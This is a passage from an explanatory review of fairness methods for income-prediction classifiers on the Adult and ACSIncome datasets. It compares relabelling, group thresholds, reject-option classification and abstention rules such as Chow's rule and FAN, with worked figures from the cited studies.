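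One of their experiments bears on the question of biased labels. They trained a classifier on the 1971 Dutch census, where the gap in recorded outcomes between men and women was 59 points, and tested it on the 2001 census, where the gap was less than half that. Widening the band raised accuracy until the gap in the predictions had fallen to about 20 points, after which accuracy fell. The early flips corrected errors because the model had learned a larger difference between men and women than existed in the later data. Adult has no later set of labels for such a test, but a developer who expects the gap in outcomes to shrink over time can still treat the loss of accuracy on its curve as an upper estimate.

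### The older method of relabelling the training data

Researchers flipped training labels before they tried flipping predictions. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call their procedure massaging. A preliminary model scores everyone in the training data. The developer then changes the labels of the highest-scoring women labelled "low" and an equal number of the lowest-scoring men labelled "high", until the same share of women and men are labelled "high", and trains the final classifier on the new labels. The number of changes needed in each group is the original gap between those shares times the number of women times the number of men, divided by the total number of people. On all of Adult that is about 2,100 women and 2,100 men, or nearly 9 per cent of the labels. The final classifier does not need sex as an input.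 Deleting the sex column alone did not reduce the gap in a decision tree's predictions, which was 16.5 points with the column and 16.7 without it.

Kamiran and Calders also drew early trade-off curves for Adult, comparing two ways of flipping a finished classifier's predictions. If the developer picks at random whom to flip within each group, each point of gap closed lowers accuracy by the same amount, the smaller group's share times (2 × accuracy − 1). For a classifier that is 86 per cent accurate, that is about 0.24 points. Flipping in order of the scores lost considerably less accuracy for all three classifiers they tried, and the loss started small and grew. They found a similar advantage when preparing training data with a variant of massaging that duplicates and removes borderline records instead of relabelling them. With a decision tree, it cut the gap from 16.5 points to 3.3 while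 accuracy fell by 1.75 points, from 86.05 to 84.3 per cent. Random flipping would have lost about 3.1 points for the same reduction.

Kamiran and colleagues later compared their band and its variants with several earlier methods, including massaging. At a gap of five points on Adult, the best new method was 84.8 per cent accurate and the best old one 84.5. The difference is about 50 people out of 16,281, and an accuracy measured on that many records has a standard error of nearly 0.3 points. The new methods also use each person's sex when predicting, which massaging was designed to avoid. Their advantage was larger on the other two datasets, at 1.1 points on the Dutch census of 2001 and 10 points on a small dataset about crime in US communities. On Adult, the main benefit of flipping after training is that the developer can change the band, or switch from sex to race, without retraining.

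### The AIF360 example and the choice of score

A worked example included with AIF360 seems to show a far greater loss of accuracy. It trains a logistic regression on 34,189 Adult records, then uses about 7,300 more to choose the band and another 7,300 or so for testing. The model uses only race, sex, age in decades and years of education, so it can produce at most 252 different scores, and moving a threshold flips everyone with the same score together. The software tries 100 positions for the centre of the band, with 50 widths for each, and keeps the best-performing combination among those with a gap of at most five points.

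| Test set | Score before | Score after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sex | 74.2% | 59.7% | 35.8 points | 3.4 points |
| By race | 74.2% | 62.0% | 22.8 points | 0.1 points |

The first two columns show balanced accuracy, although the example's own summary table abbreviates them as "Acc". Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the high earners whom the classifier gets right and the low earners whom it gets right. Because 24 per cent of the people in Adult have a high income, each high earner counts about three times as much as each low earner. A classifier that always predicts "low" has a plain accuracy of 76 per cent but a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

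This changes which flips are cheap. Let b be the overall base rate and N the number of people. Flipping one prediction then changes the two scores by these expected amounts:

plain accuracy: |2p − 1| / N

balanced accuracy: |p − b| / (2b(1 − b)N)

Flipping a prediction barely changes plain accuracy when p, the person's probability of having a high income, is near one half. It barely changes balanced accuracy when p is near the base rate, here 0.24. Changing the prediction for a man with p = 0.3 from "high" to "low" raises the expected number of correct predictions by 0.4 but lowers balanced accuracy, because 0.3 is above the base rate.

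In the example, everyone has a threshold of 0.27 before the intervention, the value that gives the best balanced accuracy. For sex, the software chose a band centred on 0.50 that extends 0.18 to either side, which raises the threshold to 0.32 for women and 0.69 for men. Women therefore gain no positive predictions and may lose some, and the gap between women and men closes because men lose many more.

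The example does not report plain accuracy, but the thresholds suggest that it rose. The starting threshold of 0.27 gave positive predictions to many people who were more likely to have a low income. All the flips for women withdraw such predictions. The new threshold for men withdraws them too, along with some predictions that were probably right (p between 0.50 and 0.69). If the model's probabilities are roughly correct, each flip with p below 0.50 gains up to 0.47 correct predictions on average, and each flip with p above 0.50 loses at most 0.37.

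Even the 14-point fall in balanced accuracy was probably larger than necessary. Lowering both thresholds together would have given positive predictions to more men and more women with p above 0.24. Each of these predictions raises balanced accuracy in expectation, and the gap could have stayed about the same. It is unclear why the search settled on a band around 0.50, though the coarse scores may have ruled out some better combinations.

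Confusing the two scores can also mislead in the opposite direction. In an experiment in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), a method that sets group thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy lost 13.3 points of plain accuracy in the worst-off group but only 3.2 points of balanced accuracy. The other methods used their default thresholds, so plain accuracy favoured them. A trade-off curve is informative only if it shows the score that the method tries to maximise.

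The AIF360 example also shows that a band chosen on one set of records may miss its target on another. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, found no statement in the toolkit's documentation of whether the method guarantees a level of fairness. The difference in positive decision rates stayed within the five-point limit on the test records. When the target was an equal share of high earners correctly identified in each racial group, the difference was 2.9 points on the records used for tuning and 11.9 on the test records. That target depends only on high earners, and the smaller group has few of them.

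### Is it better to act during training?

Many researchers build fairness into training, for instance by adding a penalty that grows with the gap, and they often report better results than from adjusting a finished model. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* compares the two approaches on Adult, with men and women as the groups. Its training penalty reached 83.3 per cent accuracy with a gap of 2.4 points, while a method applied after training reached 80.3 per cent with a gap of 5.8 points.

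But the method applied after training was designed to equalise error rates, not positive decision rates. Its difference in error rates was 2.1 points, slightly smaller than the penalty's 2.3. Its larger gap in positive decision rates is weak evidence of how well thresholds chosen to narrow that gap would work.

Cruz and Hardt set out to remove two other flaws from comparisons of this kind. First, researchers usually make the adjusted model satisfy fairness exactly, while the models trained for fairness satisfy it only roughly, which lets them keep some accuracy they would otherwise lose. Second, the methods start from different base models, so a method can seem better at achieving fairness just because it started from a better model.

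They addressed the first flaw with a procedure that finds the most accurate group thresholds for any tolerated disparity. For the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which means taking any model, including one trained for fairness, and choosing the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy with no fairness requirement. The result shows how well the model's scores predict the outcome without the constraint.

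Suppose model A, trained without a constraint, is 81 per cent accurate with a disparity of 0.30, and model B, trained for fairness, is 79 per cent accurate with a disparity of 0.10. Neither beats the other on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 80 per cent, its scores are less informative than A's, and applying group thresholds to A should match or beat B's accuracy at a disparity of 0.10.

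Cruz and Hardt ran this test with 11,000 models in eleven settings. In each setting, they combined four standard model types with five fairness methods, two that alter the data and three that act during training, for 20 combinations including the unmodified models. They trained each combination 50 times with different hyperparameters. They then picked the model with the highest validation accuracy before postprocessing and applied group thresholds to it for every tolerated disparity in steps of 0.01. They compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 models on fresh test data.

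On every dataset, the curve from that single model matched or beat the curves from all other models, within the margin of error. On ACSIncome, the chosen model was a boosted tree ensemble trained without regard to fairness. On some other tasks, it was a model trained with a fairness method, which had helped by making the scores more accurate. Adjusting thresholds also took much less computing time. One of the training methods took about ten times as long to fit as the ordinary boosted trees.

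However, the study concerned equal error rates across racial groups, not equal positive decision rates. With fine-grained scores, one threshold per group is enough to equalize positive decision rates. Equalizing both true and false positive rates usually also requires deciding some cases at random, which lowers accuracy in all but one group. Researchers have constructed cases in which adjusting a finished model for equal error rates is far from optimal. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of such cases in their data, and suggest that boosted trees already estimate probabilities on tabular data about as well as possible.

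For positive decision rates, Wilms and Heitz's theorem and the experiments on Adult described earlier also support using group thresholds. Group thresholds are more convenient too, because a single model was enough for all ten points on the curve, while two of the three training methods that Sakata and Fukuchi tested needed a new model for each point.

There is less evidence on positive decision rates for ACSIncome. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) uses this dataset and includes demographic parity among its five fairness criteria, but it compares post-processing methods (those applied after training) only with each other.

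In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) compare fairness methods that act before, during and after training, using Adult, ACSIncome and two other datasets. They focus mainly on models trained on synthetic records, which a generator produces with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. In that setting, reject option classification and a method for equalising error rates after training tended to offer the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, including when they measured fairness by positive decision rates. Reweighting the training records reliably narrowed the disparities but often lowered accuracy more. The methods that act during training kept accuracy close to that of the unmodified model but narrowed the disparities less.

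Their version of ACSIncome is also unusual because it covers 16,337 people in Utah and sets the cut-off for a high income at the state's median of 38,000 dollars. Since half the people are above the cut-off, plain and balanced accuracy are nearly equal, and a model that always gives the same answer is right only half the time. The ranking of methods may carry over to the national data, where the cut-off is 50,000 dollars, but the size of the accuracy loss may differ.

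## What happens to the gap when only uncertain predictions are rejected?

A developer can withhold uncertain predictions instead of flipping them, and leave those cases to a person. Rejection based only on uncertainty ignores sex and race and aims to raise accuracy. It usually does, but it can also widen the gap among the people who still receive a prediction.

### The standard rule

C. K. Chow developed the rule in papers of 1957 and 1970, the first of them about machines that read printed characters. If p is a person's probability of having a high income, the likelier answer is right with probability

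confidence = max(p, 1 − p)

Suppose a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of d. The developer should then reject a case whenever the chance of an error, 1 − confidence, is greater than d. In 2006 Radu Herbei and Marten Wegkamp studied the version of this rule that developers can use in practice, which replaces the unknown true value of p with a model's estimate.

Developers often fix the coverage instead of the cost. They rank held-out cases by confidence and set the cut-off so that the target share lies above it. With 1,000 cases and a target coverage of 80 per cent, the cut-off falls just above the 200 least confident. If the cut-off is 0.68, the system will reject everyone with p between 0.32 and 0.68. The held-out cases must be new to the model because models tend to be overconfident about their training data, so a cut-off set on that data would reject too many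 people later.

If the probabilities are correct, rejecting the least certain predictions gives the highest possible selective accuracy at a given coverage. Any other rule keeps some prediction that is less certain than one it rejects, so swapping the two would raise accuracy.

### Why the gap can widen

From here on, a group's positive decision rate is its share of "high" predictions among members who still have a prediction. Rejection changes this rate only if it removes "high" and "low" predictions in different proportions:

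odds after = odds before × (share of "high" predictions kept) / (share of "low" predictions kept)

The odds are the number of "high" predictions for each "low" one. In a group with a low base rate, the few "high" predictions tend to lie just above the threshold, while many "low" predictions lie far below it. Rejecting cases near the threshold therefore removes a large share of the "high" predictions and a small share of the "low" ones.

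Suppose the system rejects its predictions for 40 of the 200 invented people from the first section, with equal numbers above and below the threshold in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| "High" predictions, before and after | 42, 30 | 14, 6 |
| "Low" predictions, before and after | 58, 46 | 86, 78 |
| Coverage | 76% | 84% |
| Positive decision rate, before and after | 42%, 39% | 14%, 7% |

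The gap grows from 28 points to 32, although the system rejected more people from group A and changed nobody's prediction. When the rejections in a group fall equally on both sides, as here, the new rate follows a simple formula:

new rate − 50% = (old rate − 50%) / the group's coverage

Each group's rate moves away from 50 per cent, and for the same coverage, a rate that starts further from 50 per cent moves more. If coverage were 80 per cent in both groups, the gap would grow from 28 points to 35.

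But coverage usually differs between groups, and this can reverse the result. For example, suppose the positive decision rates are 24 per cent for men and 7 per cent for women, close to those of a typical model on Adult. If the system rejects predictions for 10 of every 100 men and 4 of every 100 women, again split equally between positive and negative predictions, the rates fall to 21.1 and 5.2 per cent. The gap narrows from 17 points to about 16 because the men's rate is also well below one half and the system rejects a larger share of men's predictions.

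### The test on ACSIncome

Lenders and colleagues tested the standard rule on ACSIncome as a baseline for their own method, which also rejects predictions it judges unfair. They used 40 per cent of the data for training, 30 per cent for testing and 15 per cent for each of two validation sets. The standard rule needs only one validation set, to choose the cut-off for 80 per cent coverage. They trained a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost (a boosted tree ensemble) with default settings, and compared their six groups by sex and race. They split the test data randomly into ten samples and averaged the results.

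The table gives each figure first with no rejection, then when only uncertain predictions are rejected. Each range is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest of the six groups.

| Model | Accuracy | Range of positive decision rates | Range of false negative rates | Range of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78% → 83% | 34 → 38 | 27 → 40 | 19 → 18 |
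| Neural network | 80% → 86% | 34 → 37 | 35 → 50 | 16 → 13 |
| XGBoost | 81% → 87% | 34 → 38 | 33 → 65 | 16 → 12 |

Accuracy rose by 5 or 6 points with every model. For the random forest, the rise implies that roughly 42 per cent of the rejected predictions were wrong, compared with 22 per cent of all predictions. The rule therefore rejected cases where the model did little better than chance. But the gap in positive decision rates grew by 3 or 4 points, and the range of false negative rates grew much more.

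The figures for the random forest show where the changes came from.

| Group | Positive decision rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 43% → 43% | 33% → 26% |
| White women | 17% → 13% | 57% → 54% |
| Black men | 17% → 12% | 57% → 61% |
| Black women | 9% → 5% | 60% → 67% |
| Men of other races | 18% → 16% | 44% → 30% |
| Women of other races | 13% → 10% | 59% → 54% |

White men's positive decision rate did not change, while every other group's fell. By the odds formula, a "high" prediction for a Black woman was about half as likely to be kept as a "low" one, while for white men the two were equally likely to be kept.

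In Lenders and colleagues' random forest results, rejecting only uncertain predictions raised the false negative rate for Black men and women and lowered it for white men and women and for men and women of other races. With the neural network and XGBoost, the rate also rose for white women. They write, however, that this kind of rejection lowers the rate only for white men and raises it for the other groups.

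Rejection can raise a group's false negative rate without adding any false negatives, because it never turns a "high" prediction into a "low" one. The rate rises when the system withholds a larger share of its correct predictions about the group's high earners than of its wrong ones. A high-earning Black woman who still receives a prediction is then more likely to receive a wrong one.

Some of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the data. With the random forest, the rises of 4 and 7 points for Black men and women are smaller than the standard errors for those groups, which are about 10 points. The direction was the same with all three models, but they share the same test data, so their results are not independent. The largest change was for Black women under XGBoost, from 62 to 80 per cent.

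The 65-point range for XGBoost also depends on a small group, men of other races, whose false negative rate of 16 per cent has an equally large standard error. XGBoost's gap between Black women and white men grew from 33 points to 60, which is still the largest increase of the three models.

### Confident errors

An early warning about this effect came from Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They worked with photographs, X-rays and text, not income data, and measured accuracy within groups. Their explanation starts from the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. They rescale confidence so that it is zero when p is one half. A system that rejects every case with a confidence below τ keeps the two ends of the margin distribution:

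selective accuracy = share with margin above τ / (share above τ + share below −τ)

In a group where the model is usually right, most of the distribution lies above zero, and cutting out the middle tends to leave a larger proportion of correct predictions. If the model is usually wrong, the cut tends to leave a larger proportion of errors. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, selective accuracy rises steadily with τ if the model is right at least half the time at full coverage, and falls steadily otherwise.

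They defined each group by its true label together with another attribute, so the equivalent here would be "high-earning Black women". The random forest on ACSIncome classifies only 40 per cent of them correctly (100 minus the false negative rate). The theory therefore predicts that rejection will lower this figure, and it fell to 33 per cent. The theory correctly predicts the direction of change in 14 of 18 cases across the high earners in all six groups and all three models. Three of the four exceptions concern women of other races, whose false negative rates have standard errors of more than 20 points. This is a good fit given that nobody has checked whether the theorem's assumptions hold for these data.

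A group can also fall behind while its accuracy improves. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent, but raised the second-worst group's from 77 to 95. Jones and colleagues compared such results with a hypothetical system that makes the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but spreads them over the groups at random. The standard rule did substantially worse than this system for the worst group.

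They also derive a condition that a group must meet to do as well as it would under the random spread. If the model misclassifies 30 per cent of the worst group and 10 per cent of everyone else, the worst group needs at least three times the concentration of cases near zero confidence that everyone else has. The condition is harder to meet when error rates differ more at the start. When they used a training method that made accuracy similar across groups before any rejection, rejection improved accuracy in every group.

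### When the gap moves either way

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, using another measure of uncertainty. They train the same kind of model many times on resampled data and reject a person's prediction when the models disagree too much. They measure agreement by self-consistency, the probability that two of these models give the person the same prediction. Their minimum is 0.75, which means that at least 87 of 101 models have to agree.

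On Adult, this method would have misclassified about 40 per cent of the people it rejected. Its error rate on the rest was 8 per cent, compared with an average of 17 per cent for a single random forest on everyone. It rejected men more often than women, and the difference between their false negative rates fell from 6.3 points to 4.1. Cooper and colleagues found that error rates were close to equal on most of their benchmarks once they accounted for disagreement between models, but Adult was one of two exceptions.

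Before rejection, the false negative figures for Adult are 5.3 per cent for women and 11.6 per cent for men, far below those in other studies of income prediction. They look more like shares of everyone in the group than shares of its high earners. If so, the model missed about half of high-earning women and four in ten high-earning men, since 11 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men have high incomes. Men would then have the higher figure only because more of them have high incomes, and the fall in the men's figure would be weak evidence that rejection made the errors more equal.

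*FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) tested this method and several others on common benchmarks, using XGBoost. One of its uncertainty measures, √(p(1 − p)), is largest at p = 0.5, so it ranks cases in the same order as the standard rule. The other methods included random rejection and methods that narrow the gap without rejecting anyone. The table shows error rates, and gaps in percentage points.

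| Method | ACS: error | ACS: gap | Adult: error | Adult: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 22.0% | 18.1 | 13.9% | 16.8 |
| Random rejection | 22.1% | 17.4 | 13.9% | 16.8 |
| Standard rule | 17.6% | 19.4 | 10.6% | 15.3 |
| Disagreement between models | 18.8% | 18.8 | 13.4% | 16.6 |
| Group thresholds, no rejection | 23.3% | 2.9 | 18.5% | 0.7 |

The gaps are between racial groups in the ACS data and between men and women in Adult. Rosenblatt and Witter call the ACS task income prediction in their results but employment prediction in their list of datasets, so the Adult figures are the safer evidence about income. The gaps appear to be calculated only over people whose predictions were not rejected. Rejecting 13 per cent of people at random on Adult left the gap unchanged, but would have reduced it by about 13 per cent if the denominator were the whole group.

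The standard rule reduced errors on both datasets, but the gap fell slightly on Adult and rose slightly on the other. The fall is about twice the variation between runs, while the rise is smaller than that variation. When Rosenblatt and Witter varied the share of rejected cases, errors fell steadily as it grew, but the gap moved up and down much as it did under random rejection. For the results on the two datasets, they had chosen the coverage, between 75 and 100 per cent, using a score that favoured a small gap as well as a low error rate, yet rejection still closed almost none of the gap. Group thresholds closed most of it but led to more errors.

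The fall on Adult matches the earlier calculation with rates of 24 and 7 per cent. The differences and ratios in the benchmark imply that the standard rule lowered the positive decision rate from about 24 to 21 per cent for men and from 7 to 5 per cent for women. Rosenblatt and Witter also compared the people whose predictions were not rejected with the whole dataset. The two were similar in most cases but differed more under the standard rule on Adult. Across their tests, features such as marital status and sex tended to differ most.

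This helps to explain why the benchmark results differ from those of the ACSIncome test, where the highest positive decision rate was 43 per cent. Rejecting cases near the threshold barely changes a rate so close to one half, so the gap widened as the lowest rate fell. On Adult, both rates could fall. The effect of uncertainty-only rejection on the gap therefore depends on the groups' initial rates and how many predictions the system rejects in each group, so a developer has to measure it for each model and dataset.

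### Rejecting only where the data rule out both answers

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, June 2026) proposes a different reason for rejecting a case. It groups people whose recorded features are identical and requires the system to give them all the same prediction. The system makes no prediction for a group if the data rule out both everyone in it having a high income and everyone in it having a low one.

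The test is Bayesian and starts from a uniform prior on the probability that a member of the group has a high income. If T of the group's N members have a high income, the posterior is a Beta(T + 1, N − T + 1) distribution. The method uses this to calculate how probable each number of high earners is in a new sample of N such people, and it rejects the group if both 0 and N are too improbable.

In a group of 6 people of whom 3 have a high income, the sample is too small to rule out either answer, and the method chooses one that also fits the data for broader groups, such as all married women in office jobs. In a group of 100 with 51 high earners, the data rule out both answers, so the system rejects everyone. The standard rule would treat the two groups almost alike, since p is close to one half in both.

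The method can also reject people about whom an ordinary model is confident. Suppose 100 of 1,000 identical people have a high income. Predicting "low" for all of them would be right 90 per cent of the time, but a new sample with no high earners is practically impossible, so the method makes no prediction. If the group were smaller, with 10 high earners among 100 people, "low" would still pass the test at the significance level used for Adult.

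This helps explain the low coverage on Adult. O'Neill and Costello reduced the data to ten features with two or three categories each, which left 1,376 distinct combinations among 45,222 people. The method rejected only 63 of these combinations, but they contained 22,798 people, or 50.4 per cent of the total. O'Neill and Costello conclude that the recorded features may not be enough to predict income reliably for much of this population. Their coarse categories probably contribute to the low coverage, because they group together people with quite different chances of a high income.

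On the remaining half, the method was 94.2 per cent accurate. A decision tree was 93.5 per cent accurate on the same people, so the high accuracy comes more from the choice of whom to reject than from better predictions. The method's accuracy was 96.3 per cent for white women, 95.8 for non-white women, 93.0 for white men and 90.8 for non-white men. All these figures come from the full dataset, which the method also used to make its predictions, so there was no held-out test. The other models were trained on about 80 per cent of the same records. The comparison also omits the standard rule at the same coverage, which would be the natural baseline.

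On Adult, Cooper and colleagues found more rejections among men, who are two thirds of the dataset. This runs against O'Neill and Costello's argument that rejection based on confidence falls most heavily on minorities, because small samples make a model less certain. The Bayesian method probably rejects white people more often, because it can only reject someone who belongs to a large group of identical people. Groups of at least 100 include 75 per cent of white people but only 25 per cent of non-white people.

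The calibration results give an estimate of how rejecting only uncertain predictions affects the gap. They compare the share of "high" predictions with the share of actual high earners among people who kept a prediction. The method predicted too few high earners in all four groups, by 1.5 points for white women, 2.5 for non-white women, 3.2 for white men and 4.8 for non-white men. Among the people it kept, the gap in predictions between any two groups is therefore within about 3 points of the difference in their actual shares of high earners. The method largely reproduces the income differences in the data, as a classifier aimed at accurate predictions would.

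## Can rejecting some cases give equal positive rates with no loss of accuracy?

Group thresholds close the gap but lower accuracy, while rejecting uncertain predictions raises accuracy but leaves most of the gap in place. Combining the two might therefore close the gap without losing accuracy. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) work out the best way to do this and conclude that a moderate amount of rejection lets a developer avoid the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

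### Fixing coverage and rates in advance

The developer first decides what share of each group will receive an automatic prediction. Schreuder and Chzhen then look for the rule that solves this problem:

minimise: P(prediction is wrong | case is kept)

so that, in every group s: P(case is kept | s) = α_s

and: P("high" | s, case is kept) = P("high" | case is kept)

The number α_s is the group's coverage. The last line is demographic parity, measured only among people who still have a prediction. Coverage can differ between groups, so a developer who wants humans to decide more of a disadvantaged group's cases can give that group a lower α_s.

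Schreuder and Chzhen chose not to assign a penalty to each rejection, because nobody can tell in advance which penalty will keep the number of rejections within what the available staff can handle.

### A strip of rejected cases in each group

The best rule gives each group two cut-offs on the predicted probability of a high income. People below the lower cut-off are labelled "low", people above the upper one are labelled "high", and the system rejects those in between. The standard rule for rejecting uncertain cases centres this rejection range on one half for everybody. Requiring equal positive rates moves the centre up for the favoured group and down for the other. The width of each group's range depends on the coverage the developer asked for.

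With two groups and equal coverage, the centres follow the earlier formula for group thresholds without rejection. (A formula in the paper's main text puts the centre at double the correct value, but the proof in the appendix has it right.)

The invented population used earlier is two thirds men and one third women. Suppose the base classifier is 85 per cent accurate, with a gap of 11.3 points, and the developer wants parity while rejecting 5 per cent of each group.

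| | "Low" | Rejected | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | p below 0.525 | 0.525 to 0.625 | above 0.625 |
| Women | p below 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.40 | above 0.40 |

This rule flips some predictions and rejects others. It changes the prediction for a woman with p = 0.45 from "low" to "high", and for a man with p = 0.51 from "high" to "low". It rejects the prediction for a man with p = 0.60, although that prediction was more certain than either of the two it flips.

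Some predictions must be flipped when the rejection rate is low. If coverage is the same in both groups and no prediction is flipped, parity requires rejecting "high" predictions in the favoured group until it has as many left per hundred members as the other group. The share rejected must therefore be at least as large as the original gap. In the example, a developer who rejects less than 11.3 per cent of each group has to flip some predictions.

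### A procedure that needs no new labels

To apply the rule, a developer needs a trained model that outputs probabilities and a fresh set of records showing each person's features and group. These records don't need to include anyone's income, because coverage and positive decision rates depend only on how the model's scores are distributed in each group.

The procedure adds a tiny amount of random noise to each score so that no two people have the same one. It then finds the cut-offs by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with fast solvers. The program treats the model's probabilities as correct when it estimates errors. Poor probabilities therefore lower accuracy, but they do not stop the procedure from reaching its targets for coverage and parity.

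Schreuder and Chzhen prove limits on how far the results can miss those targets, whatever the base model. The limits shrink as the number of unlabelled records in each group grows, so they advise collecting similar numbers from every group. At the size of their experiment on Adult, the coverage guarantee is useful because it puts women's coverage within about 5 points of the target with 95 per cent confidence. The parity guarantee is too loose to be useful, since at 90 per cent coverage it allows women's positive decision rate to differ from the overall rate by about 50 points, far more than the gap the procedure is supposed to close. The case that the method achieves parity in practice therefore rests on measurements rather than on this guarantee.

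### The test on Adult

Schreuder and Chzhen used 60 per cent of the Adult records to train a base classifier, 20 per cent without labels to set the cut-offs, and 20 per cent for testing. The groups were men and women, with equal coverage. They tried reject rates from 1 to 20 per cent in one-point steps and repeated the experiment 20 times.

With logistic regression as the base classifier, the procedure came close to its targets for coverage and parity. Accuracy on the kept cases reached that of the base classifier at moderately low reject rates and then rose above it, overall and within each group. The paper plots these results as curves but does not give the reject rate at which accuracy recovered.

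The noise mattered for random forests, which give many people identical scores. Without it, the system missed its rejection target at lower coverage. Noise of at most 0.001 fixed this and had little effect on accuracy.

They also tested the method on 1,000 German credit records, where rejecting 1 per cent of cases was enough to maintain accuracy and make the predictions much fairer. But 1 per cent of the records held out for testing is only two people, and the results varied much more between repetitions than on Adult.

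On Adult, flipping probably closed much of the gap between men's and women's positive rates. In the benchmark *FFB* (2023), a model trained without a fairness constraint was 85.4 per cent accurate and had a gap of 16.7 points. If Schreuder and Chzhen's base classifiers had a similar gap, their procedure had to flip some predictions at every reject rate up to 16 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that the accuracy gained by rejecting some cases can outweigh the accuracy lost by flipping others, but not that rejection alone can produce parity at these reject rates.

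### Adding a limit on harm to each group

Schreuder and Chzhen's problem always has a solution, because the cut-offs can move until the rates match, even if accuracy falls. Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024) also set a condition on accuracy. Their *Fair Classifiers that Abstain Without Harm* presents a two-stage method called FAN.

The first stage is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Here the unknowns are two yes-or-no decisions for each person in the training data: whether to keep the prediction and whether to flip it. The program minimises the number of wrong predictions among those it keeps, under three limits. The gap may not exceed a tolerance ε, and the share of each group that the system rejects may not exceed a maximum δ. The error rate among the kept members of each group also may not exceed the base classifier's error rate for that group,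 apart from any slack the developer allows.

The method includes flipping because rejection alone often cannot meet all three limits. Yin and colleagues give an example in which two groups have positive decision rates of 30 and 70 per cent, and the system may reject a tenth of each group. Rejecting only "high" predictions in the second group lowers its rate to 60 per cent, still 30 points above the first group's. Flipping another 20 per cent of the second group from "high" to "low" reduces the gap to 10 points.

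### How much rejection does parity need?

For demographic parity, Yin and colleagues prove exactly when the program has a solution. With two groups and no slack on accuracy, their condition simplifies to a minimum share that the group with the higher base rate must reject:

minimum rejection = (D − ε − e₁ − e₂) / (1 − e₁)

D is the difference between the base rates, e₁ is the base classifier's error rate in the group with the higher base rate, and e₂ is its error rate in the other group. If the result is zero or less, the program can meet every limit without rejecting anyone.

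In their example, the base rates differ by 0.30, the classifier is wrong for 10 per cent of each group, and the tolerance is 0.05. The classifier must reject at least (0.30 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 5.6 per cent, of the better-off group's cases. With a tolerance of 0.10, it need not reject any.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the base rates are 50 and 20 per cent. In every hundred people in the worse-off group, the program can predict "high" for all 20 high earners and use its 10 permitted errors to predict "high" for 10 low earners, which gives a rate of 30 per cent. The better-off group may have a rate of up to 35 per cent. Correct predictions would give it 50 per cent, and using the permitted errors to predict "low" for high earners lowers this to about 40. The program has to reject high earners to lower it further. With 5.6 of them rejected and 9.4 errors among the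 94.4 people kept, the rate is 35 per cent.

By this formula, a less accurate base classifier can reach parity with fewer rejections because it has a larger error allowance.

### The program knows the answers

Each step of that calculation requires knowing who has a high income. The program has this information because it runs on training data and takes the true labels as an input. It can therefore correct the classifier's wrong predictions by flipping them, then introduce other errors that narrow the gap. A system that has only the features cannot do this.

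In the Adult dataset, the base rates for men and women are about 19 points apart. The logistic regression that Ding and colleagues trained is wrong for about 7 per cent of women and, calculated from its overall accuracy, about 19 per cent of men. Those error rates add up to more than 19 points, so by the theorem exact parity requires no rejection and no loss of accuracy in either group. The program would correct every error, then wrongly predict "high" for 7 per cent of the women and "low" for 12 per cent of the men. Both groups would have a positive decision rate of 18 per cent, and accuracy for men would rise from about 81 to 88 per cent. No classifier that has to predict incomes from the features comes near this result.

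Yin and colleagues discuss the problem for equal opportunity and for equalised odds, which requires both types of error to be equally common in every group. Under these definitions the program always has a solution, because it can flip every wrong prediction to produce a perfect classifier. They call such solutions trivial and suggest requiring at least as many errors in each group as the best real classifier makes. This limits how many predictions the program can correct, but the program still uses the labels to choose whose predictions will be wrong.

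The rejections depend on the labels too. One of the paper's lemmas shows that whenever the program can satisfy its limits for demographic parity, it can do so without rejecting anyone whose true label is negative, so on income data it would need to reject only high earners. Yin and colleagues also consider a version in which rejection rates must be similar across groups for people with the same label. This extra condition may raise the program's error rate but cannot lower it.

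The theorem is therefore best read as giving a lower limit on rejection. If a program with access to the labels has to reject 5.6 per cent of a group, a real system will have to reject at least as much to meet the same conditions. A real system may still need to reject many cases when the theorem requires no rejection.

### From the program to new cases

New applicants have no labels, so FAN's second stage trains two neural networks to imitate the program's decisions using the features and the base classifier's output. One network selects whom to reject, and the other selects which of the remaining predictions to flip.

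The program doesn't use the features directly, so among people with the same group, true label and base prediction, it makes no difference whose predictions are rejected or flipped. Yin and colleagues therefore rearrange the program's decisions before training the networks, so that the networks have a pattern they can learn. Within each such set of people, they assign the rejections to the least confident predictions and the flips to the next least confident.

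For demographic parity on Adult, the rejection network agreed with the program on 94.2 per cent of the training data when the limit on rejection was 10 per cent, and on 89.9 per cent when the limit was 30 per cent. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because with a limit of 10 per cent, a network that never rejected anybody would agree with the program at least 90 per cent of the time.

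In an experiment on Adult with equal opportunity, the networks, which work without the labels, improved accuracy much less than the program, which uses them. The base classifier was 98.8 per cent accurate on one group's training records and 90.3 per cent on the other's. The program raised these figures by about 1.2 and 9.8 points, correcting practically every error. On test records, the networks raised accuracy by less than 1 point in the first group and by between 0 and about 2 points in the second, depending on the settings. They also reduced the 20-point difference in false negative rates by roughly 4 to 18 points.

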